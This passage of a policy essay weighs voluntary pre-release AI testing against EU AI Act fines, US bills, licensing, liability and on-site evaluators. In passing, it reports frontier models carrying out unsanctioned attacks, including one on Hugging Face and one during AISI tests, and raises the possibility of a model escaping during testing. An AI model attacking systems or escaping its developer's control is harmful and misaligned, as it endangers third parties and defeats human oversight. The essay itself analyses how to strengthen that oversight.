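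In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) turned this logic into advice for regulators, with enforcement arranged as a pyramid. A regulator starts at the bottom with persuasion, then moves up to warnings and fines, and at the top it can take away the company's licence. It moves up only when a company refuses to cooperate, and comes back down when the company improves. Most companies should never come close to losing their licence, but they all need to know that they could.

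The EU's powers form a similar pyramid, from technical dialogues up to requesting that a model be withdrawn. But the AI Office can't escalate if it doesn't notice that a developer's answers are incomplete, and developers may doubt that the Commission would ban a model that thousands of European businesses use.

### Staying out of Europe

Companies have repeatedly delayed or withheld AI products in Europe. In July 2024 Meta said it wouldn't release its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulation. Apple kept its AI features off European iPhones until the spring of 2025. OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in December 2024 but didn't offer it in the EU until the end of February.

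The AI Office could not yet seek fines, so none of these companies was avoiding one from it. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, and Meta's dispute was mostly about data protection. But those laws also carry large fines, so the delays are reasonable evidence of what companies do when they find a law risky or unclear. They also suggest that the products usually arrive eventually. British customers had to wait for Sora too, although Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act.

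A developer that made a fifth of its €30 billion turnover in the EU would lose €6 billion in sales a year by leaving for good, compared with a maximum fine of €900 million. Short delays are much more likely, and a developer would leave only if it expected repeated fines or thought that complying would cost a great deal more.

A delay can weaken the check as well as annoy customers, because it usually postpones the Commission's right to demand access. But fines probably didn't cause the best-known recent delay, that of Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

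Meta's refusal to sign the Code of Practice in July 2025 looks more like a decision to share only the legal minimum. Meta said the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Its main rivals faced the same fines and signed anyway. The Code gave them a simpler way to show that they were obeying the law, and they would have had little reason to want that if there were no penalty for breaking it. Fines therefore probably helped persuade some companies to make promises, even if the fines made Meta more cautious.

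### What Britain is afraid of losing

On 12 October 2026 AISI announced that it would help develop best practice for frontier developers. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it wrote that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements" but wants to contribute to an industry-wide effort. The same day, after weeks of uncertainty, Kanishka Narayan confirmed that AISI would keep its pre-release access. That would have been an awkward moment to ask for power over the companies involved. But AISI has never been a regulator, so AISI's statement may just describe its job.

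That same month, ministers elsewhere in the government were less restrained and proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026) writes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms.

There is no public sign yet that developers have given AISI less access since the clause was proposed. In December AISI reported results from a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. This is weak evidence that legal powers don't scare developers away, since Anthropic may have handed over the model before it knew about the clause, and a proposed power is less frightening than a fine.

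Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, still thinks the risk is serious. In a BBC interview on 6 December, he rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models, saying Britain could lose access to overseas technology if it acted alone (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026; Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, 2026). The day before, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, had argued that developers should let independent researchers examine advanced models before selling them, comparing this to safety checks on aircraft and medicines.

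Reynolds' worry is more convincing for Britain than for the EU, whose economy is about five times as large. A developer might well skip the British market for a few months if a new law delayed its launch. But Britain could lose two separate things: its customers' access to finished products, and AISI's access to unfinished ones. AISI's access had already been interrupted in September at the White House's request, without any British law.

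In November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, chaired by Liam Byrne, took the opposite view. Their report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), praises AISI's work and supports protecting the cooperation behind it, but points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. The report lists the lack of legal powers over access as one of ten gaps in British AI policy.

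### Has disclosure fallen since the summer?

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed attacks by their models in the summer of 2026, and by December the Commission was preparing to investigate both companies. A lawyer at another developer could reasonably conclude that disclosing less is safer.

There is no clear sign yet that developers have followed that advice. OpenAI published AISI's unfavourable findings about GPT-6 Astra ten days after the Commission sent its August requests. However, OpenAI had probably planned most of the document containing those findings before the requests arrived, and dropping them at the last minute would have upset AISI.

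AISI has also kept publishing. On 23 October its blog carried a study of why Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned attack during AISI's own tests. That is good for the public, but it is weak evidence about whether companies are holding back, because AISI doesn't risk a European fine.

Counting public disclosures won't show whether fines make developers less willing to cooperate, because the count also depends on how many incidents occur. Suppose developers have five serious incidents one year and disclose four, then have fifteen the next year and disclose eight. Disclosures have doubled, but the share of incidents disclosed has fallen from 80% to 53%. The number of incidents may well be growing, because agents are doing more work by themselves.

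A better measure would be how often outsiders discover an incident before the developer reports it. If victims, journalists and whistleblowers made a growing share of the first reports, developers would probably be hiding more. The AI Office could track this without publishing individual reports. It would have to count confidential reports too, since developers might tell the office more while telling the public less.

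### Credit for coming forward

Supporters of the Act can reply that it rewards cooperation, since the Commission takes into account a developer's commitments under the Code, or during a dialogue, when it sets a fine. A developer that made useful commitments and mostly kept them could expect to pay less.

Developers of general-purpose models can't count on a lower fine for reporting their own violations. For most other AI products, Article 99 of the EU AI Act directs national authorities to consider whether a company reported its own violation and how well it cooperated. Article 101, which covers fines for general-purpose models, has no such instruction. The Commission can still be lenient, because its fines must be proportionate, and it could remove much of the uncertainty by publishing a policy on reducing fines for developers that report themselves.

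A regulator that offered a discount for confessing would have to set it carefully. In the earlier example, a developer hides poor safety tests and has a one-in-twenty chance of a €450 million fine, so keeping quiet costs it an expected €22.5 million. Confessing would cost €45 million even with a 90% discount. A developer that cared only about money would therefore stay silent unless the discount was more than 95%.

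A discount that large could encourage developers to cut corners and confess later. The Environmental Protection Agency addresses this by recovering whatever the company saved. If the developer had saved €50 million on its tests, repaying it would again cost more than staying silent. But if better testers raised the chance of a fine to one in four, the expected cost of silence would rise to €112.5 million, and the developer would be better off confessing and repaying the €50 million.

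## Can a law be weakened or left unused as easily as a promise is dropped?

A law is much harder to cancel than a promise, but almost as easy to neglect. Removing the fines from the AI Act would take a proposal from the Commission and the agreement of the European Parliament and most EU governments, but the fines could go unused without anyone's agreement. A developer deciding how far to cooperate with the Commission also has to guess how long the threat of a fine will last.

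### Four ways a legal check can fail

| What happens | Who has to act | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| The EU repeals the law | Commission, Parliament and Council | Probably a year or more |
| The EU amends or delays it | The same three | About eight months in the latest case |
| Officials don't enforce it | Nobody | No time at all |
| A court rules against the regulator | A developer that sues, then the judges | Often two years or more |
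| *For comparison:* a developer ends voluntary access | The developer | A day |

The Council represents the EU's 27 national governments. To pass a Commission proposal, it normally needs the support of at least 15 of them, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Normally, only the Commission can propose EU laws, so even a hostile majority in Parliament couldn't start a repeal by itself.

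The rules on how deep access can go have less protection. The Act gives the Commission the right to evaluate models, but the details about weights, internal access and logging are in the Implementing Regulation of July 2026. The Commission can rewrite that regulation after a vote by a committee of national officials, without a vote in Parliament. A future Commission could therefore keep its right to evaluate models but give up much of the access that makes evaluations useful.

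### Two decisions on one day

People often cite President Biden's executive order on AI as proof that legal duties on developers don't last. The order, signed on 30 October 2023, told the Commerce Department to make companies report on their most powerful models, those trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office and less than 15 months after it was signed.

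Congress had never voted on that duty. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president collect information from industry for national defence but doesn't oblige him to. Trump could therefore end the duty without changing the 1950 law. The case is good evidence that executive orders are fragile, but little evidence that statutes are.

Trump's treatment of TikTok that same day is more worrying for supporters of statutes. In 2024 Congress passed a law, with large majorities in both parties, that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to American app stores. The Supreme Court upheld it unanimously on 17 January 2025. Three days later Trump told the attorney general not to enforce it for 75 days, and he kept extending the delay until the owner completed a deal for the American business a year later.

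The unenforced law still affected what companies did, because a company that ignores such a law risks later enforcement. The law allowed penalties of $5,000 per user, and Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their American app stores until mid-February, when the attorney general assured them that they wouldn't face penalties.

Developers in Europe have the same worry. Suppose a developer refuses access in 2027 because it believes today's officials are timid. The current Commission's term ends in 2029, but the time limit for fines is long enough that a later Commission could still punish the refusal. A developer that drops a voluntary agreement doesn't risk a later fine for doing so.

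### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus shows how quickly EU institutions can weaken a law when they agree. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, and it took effect 250 days later, on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Parliament had adopted its negotiating position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99* reported.

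The amendments postponed duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, six days before they were due to start. These duties now begin on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. The amendments also delayed the duties for high-risk systems in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices, by a year to 2 August 2028.

The Commission kept its powers over general-purpose models. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), makes 43 numbered amendments to the AI Act, but none changes Articles 88 to 94, on supervising models, or Article 101, on fines. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) also concludes that the postponement did not affect the August 2026 powers. The Commission did lose the option of formally approving a code of practice and giving it "general validity" across the EU.

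The official reasons for the delay were that technical standards were late and countries hadn't set up their authorities. Neither reason applied to the model rules, since developers already had a Code of Practice and the AI Office existed. Most of the duties in those rules had also been in force for a year. Legislators probably find it easier to postpone a duty that hasn't started than to remove one that companies have spent money on meeting.

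Raposo (2026) thinks the Act regulates too much, and complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes were mostly cosmetic and mainly gave Brussels more time. If she's right, even a simplification campaign with broad political support undid little of the law. But Brussels has now shown that it will reopen the Act under pressure, and a later amendment could change the model rules.

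### Washington and the state laws

American states have passed their own AI laws, and opponents in Washington have tried several times to override them. A federal statute can do this because federal law prevails over conflicting state law, but an executive order can't do it alone.

- In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1.
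- Republican leaders tried to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill late that year, and gave up.
- In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome.
- In June 2026 Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

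In return, the June draft would have written existing federal programmes into law, Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. It would also have required audits of four leading developers twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

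Congress had not overridden the state laws by early December 2026, and Transformer reported that none of the three main proposals for regulating frontier AI would replace stronger state rules. The Democrats' victory in the November elections makes an override less likely. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue, though the election could also bring a federal standard.

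The difficulty of passing federal laws protects the state laws, but it also makes a new federal check harder to create. Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill from the new Congress will have to survive a veto by a president who favours light regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each house.

### American pressure on Brussels

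The White House can't repeal an EU law, but it can impose trade penalties on the EU for enforcing one. In February 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes, fines or rules he considered unfair to American companies. After the Commission fined Apple and Meta that April, the White House called the fines "economic extortion". In August Trump also threatened to restrict exports of American chips.

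The next month, the Commission delayed a decision on Google's advertising business, reportedly because its trade commissioner objected, but within days it fined the company €2.95 billion. This was its second-largest fine on Google, so it hadn't become noticeably timid. Trump responded by threatening a trade investigation.

The fine on X in December 2025 brought more threats. The US trade representative's office named European companies that could face restrictions, including SAP, Spotify and the AI developer Mistral. The State Department also barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner closely associated with the Digital Services Act, from entering the United States.

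None of this visibly changed the Commission's course. It fined Google again in July 2026 and sent its first AI requests in August. According to Uuk, Virkkunen acknowledged in the autumn that Washington opposed international AI regulation but said the EU would keep enforcing its rules.

Pressure could still affect the timing and size of fines, and outsiders can't easily measure that effect. The Commission both enforces the AI Act and negotiates trade with Washington, so the commissioners who approve a fine also have to worry about tariffs on European cars. The Act sets no deadline for opening a case, so officials can wait for a trade dispute to pass without admitting it.

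### Is the Commission already too slow?

AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) reports that officials insist the AI Act is strong enough because it is backed by fines and bans. But Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, told a Politico podcast in September 2026 that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted and that the Commission's working methods didn't suit such a fast-changing technology.

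The New York Times reached a similar conclusion after more than 20 interviews. According to Uuk's summary, it found that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation, and that von der Leyen and her colleagues had not decided whether to step up regulation. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who chairs the AI Act's scientific panel, told the newspaper that "there are no adults in this room" (quoted in Parekh, 2026, *AI*).

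Voss spoke less than two months after the Commission gained its powers, which is too soon to accuse it of abandoning them. The criticism of its resources is stronger. The Omnibus added a promise that the AI Office "shall be allocated adequate resources", but made this subject to the normal budget procedure, so the promise doesn't guarantee any particular sum.

The Omnibus also contains a small protection against neglect. If a national authority has good reason to suspect that an AI system under the office's supervision breaks the Act, it can ask the office to act. The office must say within four months whether it will, and give reasons if it won't. National authorities have no equivalent right to an answer about a general-purpose model. A lawsuit to force an evaluation would probably fail, because Article 92 leaves the decision to the Commission.

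### Losing in court

A court can take away a power that a regulator believed it had. In 2021 the European Commission began reviewing a merger between two American companies, Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, and Grail, which was developing a blood test for cancer. Grail had no revenue in Europe. Illumina completed the purchase without permission, and in 2023 the Commission fined it €432 million. In September 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had no authority to review the merger. The Commission withdrew its decisions, including the fine.

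The Commission could lose a case about AI in the same way. If it fined a developer because a model escaped during testing, and judges ruled that the Act didn't cover the escape, the developer wouldn't have to pay and every other developer would learn that the Commission couldn't fine it over unreleased models.

Court cases also have an advantage over broken agreements. Judges have to publish their reasons, while a developer that ends an agreement doesn't have to explain itself, as Anthropic's silence about Mythos 5.1 showed. A ruling against the Commission on one power would also usually leave its other powers intact, and legislators could then try to close the gap.

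### When norms last longer than laws

Some voluntary arrangements have outlived laws on similar subjects. London's Takeover Panel, which polices bids for public companies, started in 1968 with no legal powers. Companies nearly always obeyed it, because a bidder that defied the panel risked losing the banks and brokers it needed to finish a deal. Parliament gave the panel legal powers only in 2006, after an EU directive required a change. While the panel was still working without them, Parliament passed a major Financial Services Act in 1986 and replaced it in 2000.

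Mutual interest could support AI testing in the same way. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for a slowdown to let safety research catch up, and that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea. OpenAI had by then paused training for a second time since July, according to Parekh, although no regulator could have fined it for continuing.

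Agreements may also fail more gradually than laws. If five developers each have a 10% chance of ending their agreement in a given year, and decide independently, there is a 41% chance that at least one leaves but only a 1 in 100,000 chance that all five do. By contrast, one amendment to the AI Act could free every developer from its obligations at once.

But developers don't always decide independently. The White House's September request covered both of AISI's main American partners, and AISI lost access to both at the same time. AISI also lacks the Takeover Panel's allies, so a developer that shuts it out can still find customers and investors. Norms last longest when breaking them has consequences, and so far a developer would lose little by breaking this one.

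### Which tests does a statute pass?

A statute is a more durable check than an agreement when a developer changes its mind. The developer can leave an agreement in a day, but to escape the AI Act it has to win in court, persuade three EU institutions to change the law, or give up its European customers.

A law also withstands competition better than a promise does, though less decisively. Every developer that sells in Europe has the same duties, so none can get ahead by dropping them. Competition between countries is a bigger threat to the law, because politicians who fear falling behind can delay it for everyone, as they did with the high-risk rules.

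The statute has so far withstood pressure from a foreign government better than the agreement has, but its record is short. A White House request interrupted AISI's early access, while more than a year of threats over tariffs and visas didn't stop the Commission from fining American companies. The Commission hasn't yet had to choose between a trade deal and a fine on a frontier developer.

A law is harder to cancel than a voluntary agreement, since British ministers could close AISI without a vote in Parliament. But a law can still go unused, because the Commission can choose not to exercise its power under the AI Act to evaluate models. If the Act required a minimum number of evaluations each year, the Commission could not legally leave that power unused.

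## What other legal designs exist, and would they hold better than fines?

Requiring approval before release would probably hold better than the EU's fines against a developer that wants to keep testers out, because the developer couldn't sell its new model until it let them in. It would also put the regulator under constant pressure to hurry. American states have so far passed much more modest laws, which impose tiny penalties on companies that fail to publish documents or report incidents.

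### What the state laws penalise

Under SB 53, in effect since January 2026, California can penalise a large developer for failing to publish a safety framework, reporting a serious incident late, making a false statement about its risks, or breaking its own framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and adds annual independent audits from 2028.

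SB 53 turns some voluntary promises into legal duties, because each company writes its own framework and must then follow it. A developer that promises six weeks of outside testing and does three has broken the law. This gives its lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague, for example by not saying how long testing will last.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around rules under which companies adopt and publish safety frameworks. Stronger rules have been harder to enact. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which had larger penalties and would have required annual audits from 2026.

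Neither California's law nor New York's entitles an official to use a model. California's emergency services office receives confidential summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally, so it may learn about models that the European Commission can't yet examine, but the companies write those summaries themselves. Illinois's auditors should get closer to the models, though an auditor can check that a company followed its procedures without running a model.

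The California and New York laws don't authorize regulators to impose fines either, since the attorney general has to sue and win. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, the state laws cap liability at between $1 million and $3 million. Both states count a company as large when its annual revenue passes $500 million. A developer just above that line takes in $1 million about every 17 and a half hours. A developer with $30 billion in revenue takes in $1 million every 17 and a half minutes, and its maximum fine under EU law would be roughly 900 times that amount.

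The publicity from a lawsuit might hurt a developer more than the penalty. Even so, these laws are far better at getting companies to publish documents than at getting them to let testers in. The rules for large developers also wouldn't cover a well-funded new developer with a powerful model but few sales.

### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI and had passed none of them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

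| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy |
| Who tests | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Must the government approve a release? | No, but it can block one | Yes | It can block one, and models must meet its standards |
| Stage | Introduced in July, since revised | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft of 2 December |

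The SAFE AI Act would require models to be tested before a company uses them internally, as well as before release. The models that attacked Hugging Face in July were unreleased, so a law that covered only releases would have missed them. The bill would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain new capabilities and require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. Emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost immediately, but most other measures would not start for 18 months.

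The July version of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would have licensed private organisations judge whether a very large developer's safety measures are good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. "Very large" means more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Large developers below that level would only need a yearly audit of whether they followed their own frameworks.

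The July text tries to deter verifiers from being lenient. A verifier would lose its licence if the models it had passed turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. A verifier that ignored a flaw to please a client would therefore risk its whole business, but it might do so anyway if it thought the regulator was unlikely to discover the flaw.

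Less sensibly, the same text covers only models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and lets the regulator raise that threshold but not lower it. Training methods keep improving, so a future model could be as dangerous as the covered ones but fall outside the law because it needed less computing.

### What supporters and opponents say

In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and others sent Senate leaders a letter asking for binding government safety standards and mandatory, independent audits. They wrote that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, argued for placing independent monitors inside AI companies and requiring every company by law to accept them.

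Supporters of private verifiers worry that the government couldn't keep up. The Foundation for American Innovation likes the FRONTIER Act because it leaves assessment to specialists, while the Commerce Department licenses them and steps in only when a catastrophe is imminent. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, argues in a collection of statements published by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and freezing them won't work. He wants verifiers to compete.

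The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) is less convinced that a new market of private verifiers is necessary. It argues that because there are only about five frontier labs, the government might test their models faster and more independently than private firms could. That seems right for now. A market would also let developers choose their verifier, and they will be tempted to choose the easiest.

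The United States already has some of the delays and official favouritism that opponents of licensing fear. The Center for American Progress argues that the export restrictions and launch requests of 2026 amount to licensing in practice, even though the president's order disclaims it. In August, five Democratic senators complained about unpredictable oversight and opaque standards (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as formalising what the administration is already doing. A developer that has to seek permission anyway could be better off under a statute with published standards and a right of appeal.

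According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a confidential draft bill from Anthropic would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Labs could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

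Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft bill might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that, after other safety advocates also objected, the company said it would revise the bill. Hashim's objection is strong because a model's danger is often uncertain before release, and under a rule like Anthropic's that uncertainty would count in favour of launching.

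### How a licence changes the incentive

Suppose a developer with a turnover of €30 billion refuses to let testers examine a new model that would bring in €500 million a month in Europe. Under the AI Act, the developer can keep selling the model while the Commission builds its case. If that takes two years, the model will have brought in €12 billion before the developer faces a fine of at most €900 million.

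If the developer needed a licence, it would earn nothing while it refused testers access. In the first two months it would forgo €1 billion, more than the maximum fine. The regulator would only have to withhold approval until its testers had what they needed, without proving a breach, holding a hearing or defending a penalty in court.

Licensing also helps when officials neglect evaluations. Under the AI Act, a developer is probably pleased if officials don't evaluate its model. Under a licensing law, it can't launch until they do, so it will quickly complain that the regulator needs more staff.

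The incentive depends on what happens when a deadline passes. When an American company applied to sell thalidomide in 1960, a new drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept sending the application back as incomplete, and the company never got approval. In other countries the drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Congress ended automatic approval in 1962. The Institute for Security and Technology found a similar weakness in a blueprint for compulsory testing by CAISI. Under that blueprint, developers could release a model once the deadline passed, so the requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity".

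### What drug approval costs

The FDA aims to finish a standard review of a new drug within ten months of accepting the application. Developers often replace their best AI models within that time, so a regulator as slow as the FDA would regularly approve models that were already out of date. An AI regulator would need to finish its reviews in weeks. The White House's voluntary scheme gives the government up to 30 days, which might be enough for a focused test but not for a careful study of every serious risk.

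The harm done by a slow regulator is hard to see, because the people who would have benefited from a delayed product may never find out. The victims of a dangerous product, by contrast, may appear on the news. This difference can make officials too cautious, although patients' groups and companies push hard for approval. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, after its outside advisers had overwhelmingly rejected the evidence for it.

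Drug companies have helped pay for the FDA's drug reviews since 1992, and the fee for a major application is now more than $4 million. In return, the FDA agrees to review deadlines, which it renegotiates with the industry every five years. The money lets it hire far more reviewers than it otherwise could, but the deadlines may distort their decisions. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, one of the editors of *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, and two colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, though the FDA disputed their data.

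An AI licence also wouldn't stop a developer from selling its older models, or from launching everywhere except Europe. A licence that covered only release wouldn't apply to a model the developer kept for its own researchers, which could become the most important case if AI does a growing share of AI research.

### Evaluators inside the company

The SAFE AI Act's government evaluators would see a developer's work while it was in progress. They could notice that the developer had dropped a scheduled safety test, or ask an engineer in person why a result looked odd. An outside tester who received only the finished model could do neither. Hungary has proposed a similar system for Europe, with EU safety teams inside developers.

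On-site supervision can become routine, as it has at large American banks, where examiners work on the premises for much of the year. But people who share a building with a company's staff start to see things as the staff do. A review commissioned by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in 2009, after the financial crisis, found that its supervisors were too deferential to the banks and too reluctant to speak up. Nuclear regulators limit this problem by moving their resident inspectors to a different plant after several years, but there are few frontier AI developers to rotate inspectors between.

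Placing ten evaluators at each of five companies would require 50 people, more than the AI Office's whole evaluation unit had in July 2026. All of them would need to be skilled enough for the company's engineers to take them seriously. Getting foreign evaluators accepted would be even harder. A White House that objected to British testers using finished models would probably object more strongly to European officials working inside a San Francisco laboratory.

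### Making developers pay for harm

Liability for harm makes a developer pay for what its model does rather than for breaking a rule about testing. The SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September senators were also negotiating a bill that would create a duty of care for AI companies, although that draft would have overridden state laws.

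Liability doesn't depend much on officials. If a developer's agents break into a company's computers, the company can sue even when the regulator is short of staff or afraid of a trade dispute. A court can then order the developer to hand over internal documents, so victims may learn things that no inspector asked about.

Liability is limited because a developer can't pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 risk each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the company can lose at most its own value, so its expected loss is only $100 million a year. Liability therefore suits break-ins and fraud better than the catastrophes that worry testers most. Compulsory insurance would help, if an insurer would offer it. Liability also doesn't let anyone examine the model until after something has gone wrong.

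### A tester that can compel access but can't fine

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates transport accidents. It can subpoena evidence, but only other agencies can fine an airline or ground an aircraft. People suing for damages after a crash can't use the board's official report as evidence. A bad report can still do a manufacturer serious harm, but the manufacturer isn't handing documents directly to the people who will set its fine.

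The board also invites manufacturers to help with its investigations, which they value because they learn early what went wrong. In 2018 it removed Tesla from an investigation for releasing information about a fatal crash without permission. In 2024 it stopped sharing information with Boeing from an inquiry into a door panel that blew out in flight, after the company talked to reporters. So the board can reward companies for cooperating and still demand evidence from those that don't.

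Britain could pass a law giving AISI a court-enforceable right to test models before release, and leave fines to a separate regulator. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the government would make its testing agreements with developers legally binding and turn AISI into an independent body. No such law followed, and two years later Jonathan Reynolds warned against mandatory tests. The proposed clause on inspecting AI companies would give powers to the government rather than make AISI a regulator, so it might keep testing separate from fines, depending on how ministers used those powers.

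It is hard to decide what the tester must tell the regulator. Developers will treat the two as one body if the tester passes on everything, but a tester that passes on nothing could discover a serious danger and have no way to stop the launch, which is close to the Ada Lovelace Institute's complaint about AISI today. A reasonable rule would have the tester report refusals, false answers and serious unfixed dangers, and keep early drafts and repaired flaws to itself. The regulator could still investigate those flaws if it learned of them elsewhere.

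The FRONTIER Act also separates testing from enforcement, since private verifiers would do the assessments. Under the preceding June draft, an attorney general would have asked a court to act when a verifier found a product too dangerous to release, according to Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. The July bill would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders, even for models used only inside a company, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. That would be faster, but it would also give a politician much more discretion. The SAFE AI Act would instead combine the two roles by making CAISI a regulator. Developers currently show CAISI models with reduced safeguards, and they might become more guarded if it were a regulator.

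### Making the regulator test, and charging by the day

American law requires federal regulators to examine every insured bank on site at least once a year, or every 18 months for smaller banks in good health. Regulators can't skip an examination because a bank is influential, though they may still do it badly. A similar rule for AI would require an evaluation of every model above a set capability level.

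The AI Office might not have enough people to test every such model. Suppose five developers each release six a year, making 30. Testing each model for four serious risks, with three people spending 20 working days on each risk, would take 240 working days of staff time, or 7,200 a year for all 30. If each tester works 220 days a year, the office would need about 33 testers. That is nearly the whole evaluation unit as it stood in July 2026, which would leave hardly anyone to study incidents or check developers' reports. A duty to test only each developer's most capable new model would be more realistic.

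The office might meet its quota with 30 shallow tests instead of five good ones. The law could set a minimum depth for each test, for example by requiring access to the version of the model without safeguards and enough computing time for repeated attempts. Testers should still be free to spend longer on a model that worries them.

These tests require access to a developer's model, and a daily penalty could make refusal more expensive. The AI Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, a bill already in Congress, would require developers to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy. A developer that refused, or released a model without taking part, would owe at least $1 million a day, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The article calls this enough to hurt even the largest companies, which seems optimistic. A developer with annual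 revenue of $30 billion takes in about $82 million a day, so the minimum penalty would be just over 1% of its sales.

Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the July summary of the bill, gives the same figure, $1 million per violation per day, as a maximum. One violation lasting a full year could cost up to $365 million. That is far more than the state laws allow, but the biggest developers could still afford it. A daily penalty based on turnover, like the one the EU now has for some AI systems, would keep up with their growth.

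### Could the industry police itself?

American nuclear power is a partial counterexample to Rep. Sara Jacobs's claim that "no industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception" (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year the companies that ran nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another.

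Every company that operates a nuclear plant in the United States belongs to the institute. Teams that include engineers from other companies visit each plant about every two years, watch people work and grade the plant. The institute doesn't publish the grades, but it shares them with the companies' chief executives, who dislike having their peers see them ranked last. The industry's insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums.

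Secrecy helps the inspectors get frank answers. A campaign group once sued to obtain reports that the institute had voluntarily given to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the commission withhold them, partly because companies might otherwise stop providing such information. The public therefore has to trust the inspections without seeing most of the process or its results.

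The institute also needed the regulator. It criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its owner to fix the problems. In 1987 the commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then sent the board a scathing assessment of the company's management, and the two top executives left. Peer pressure seems to have worked much better once the plant was losing money.

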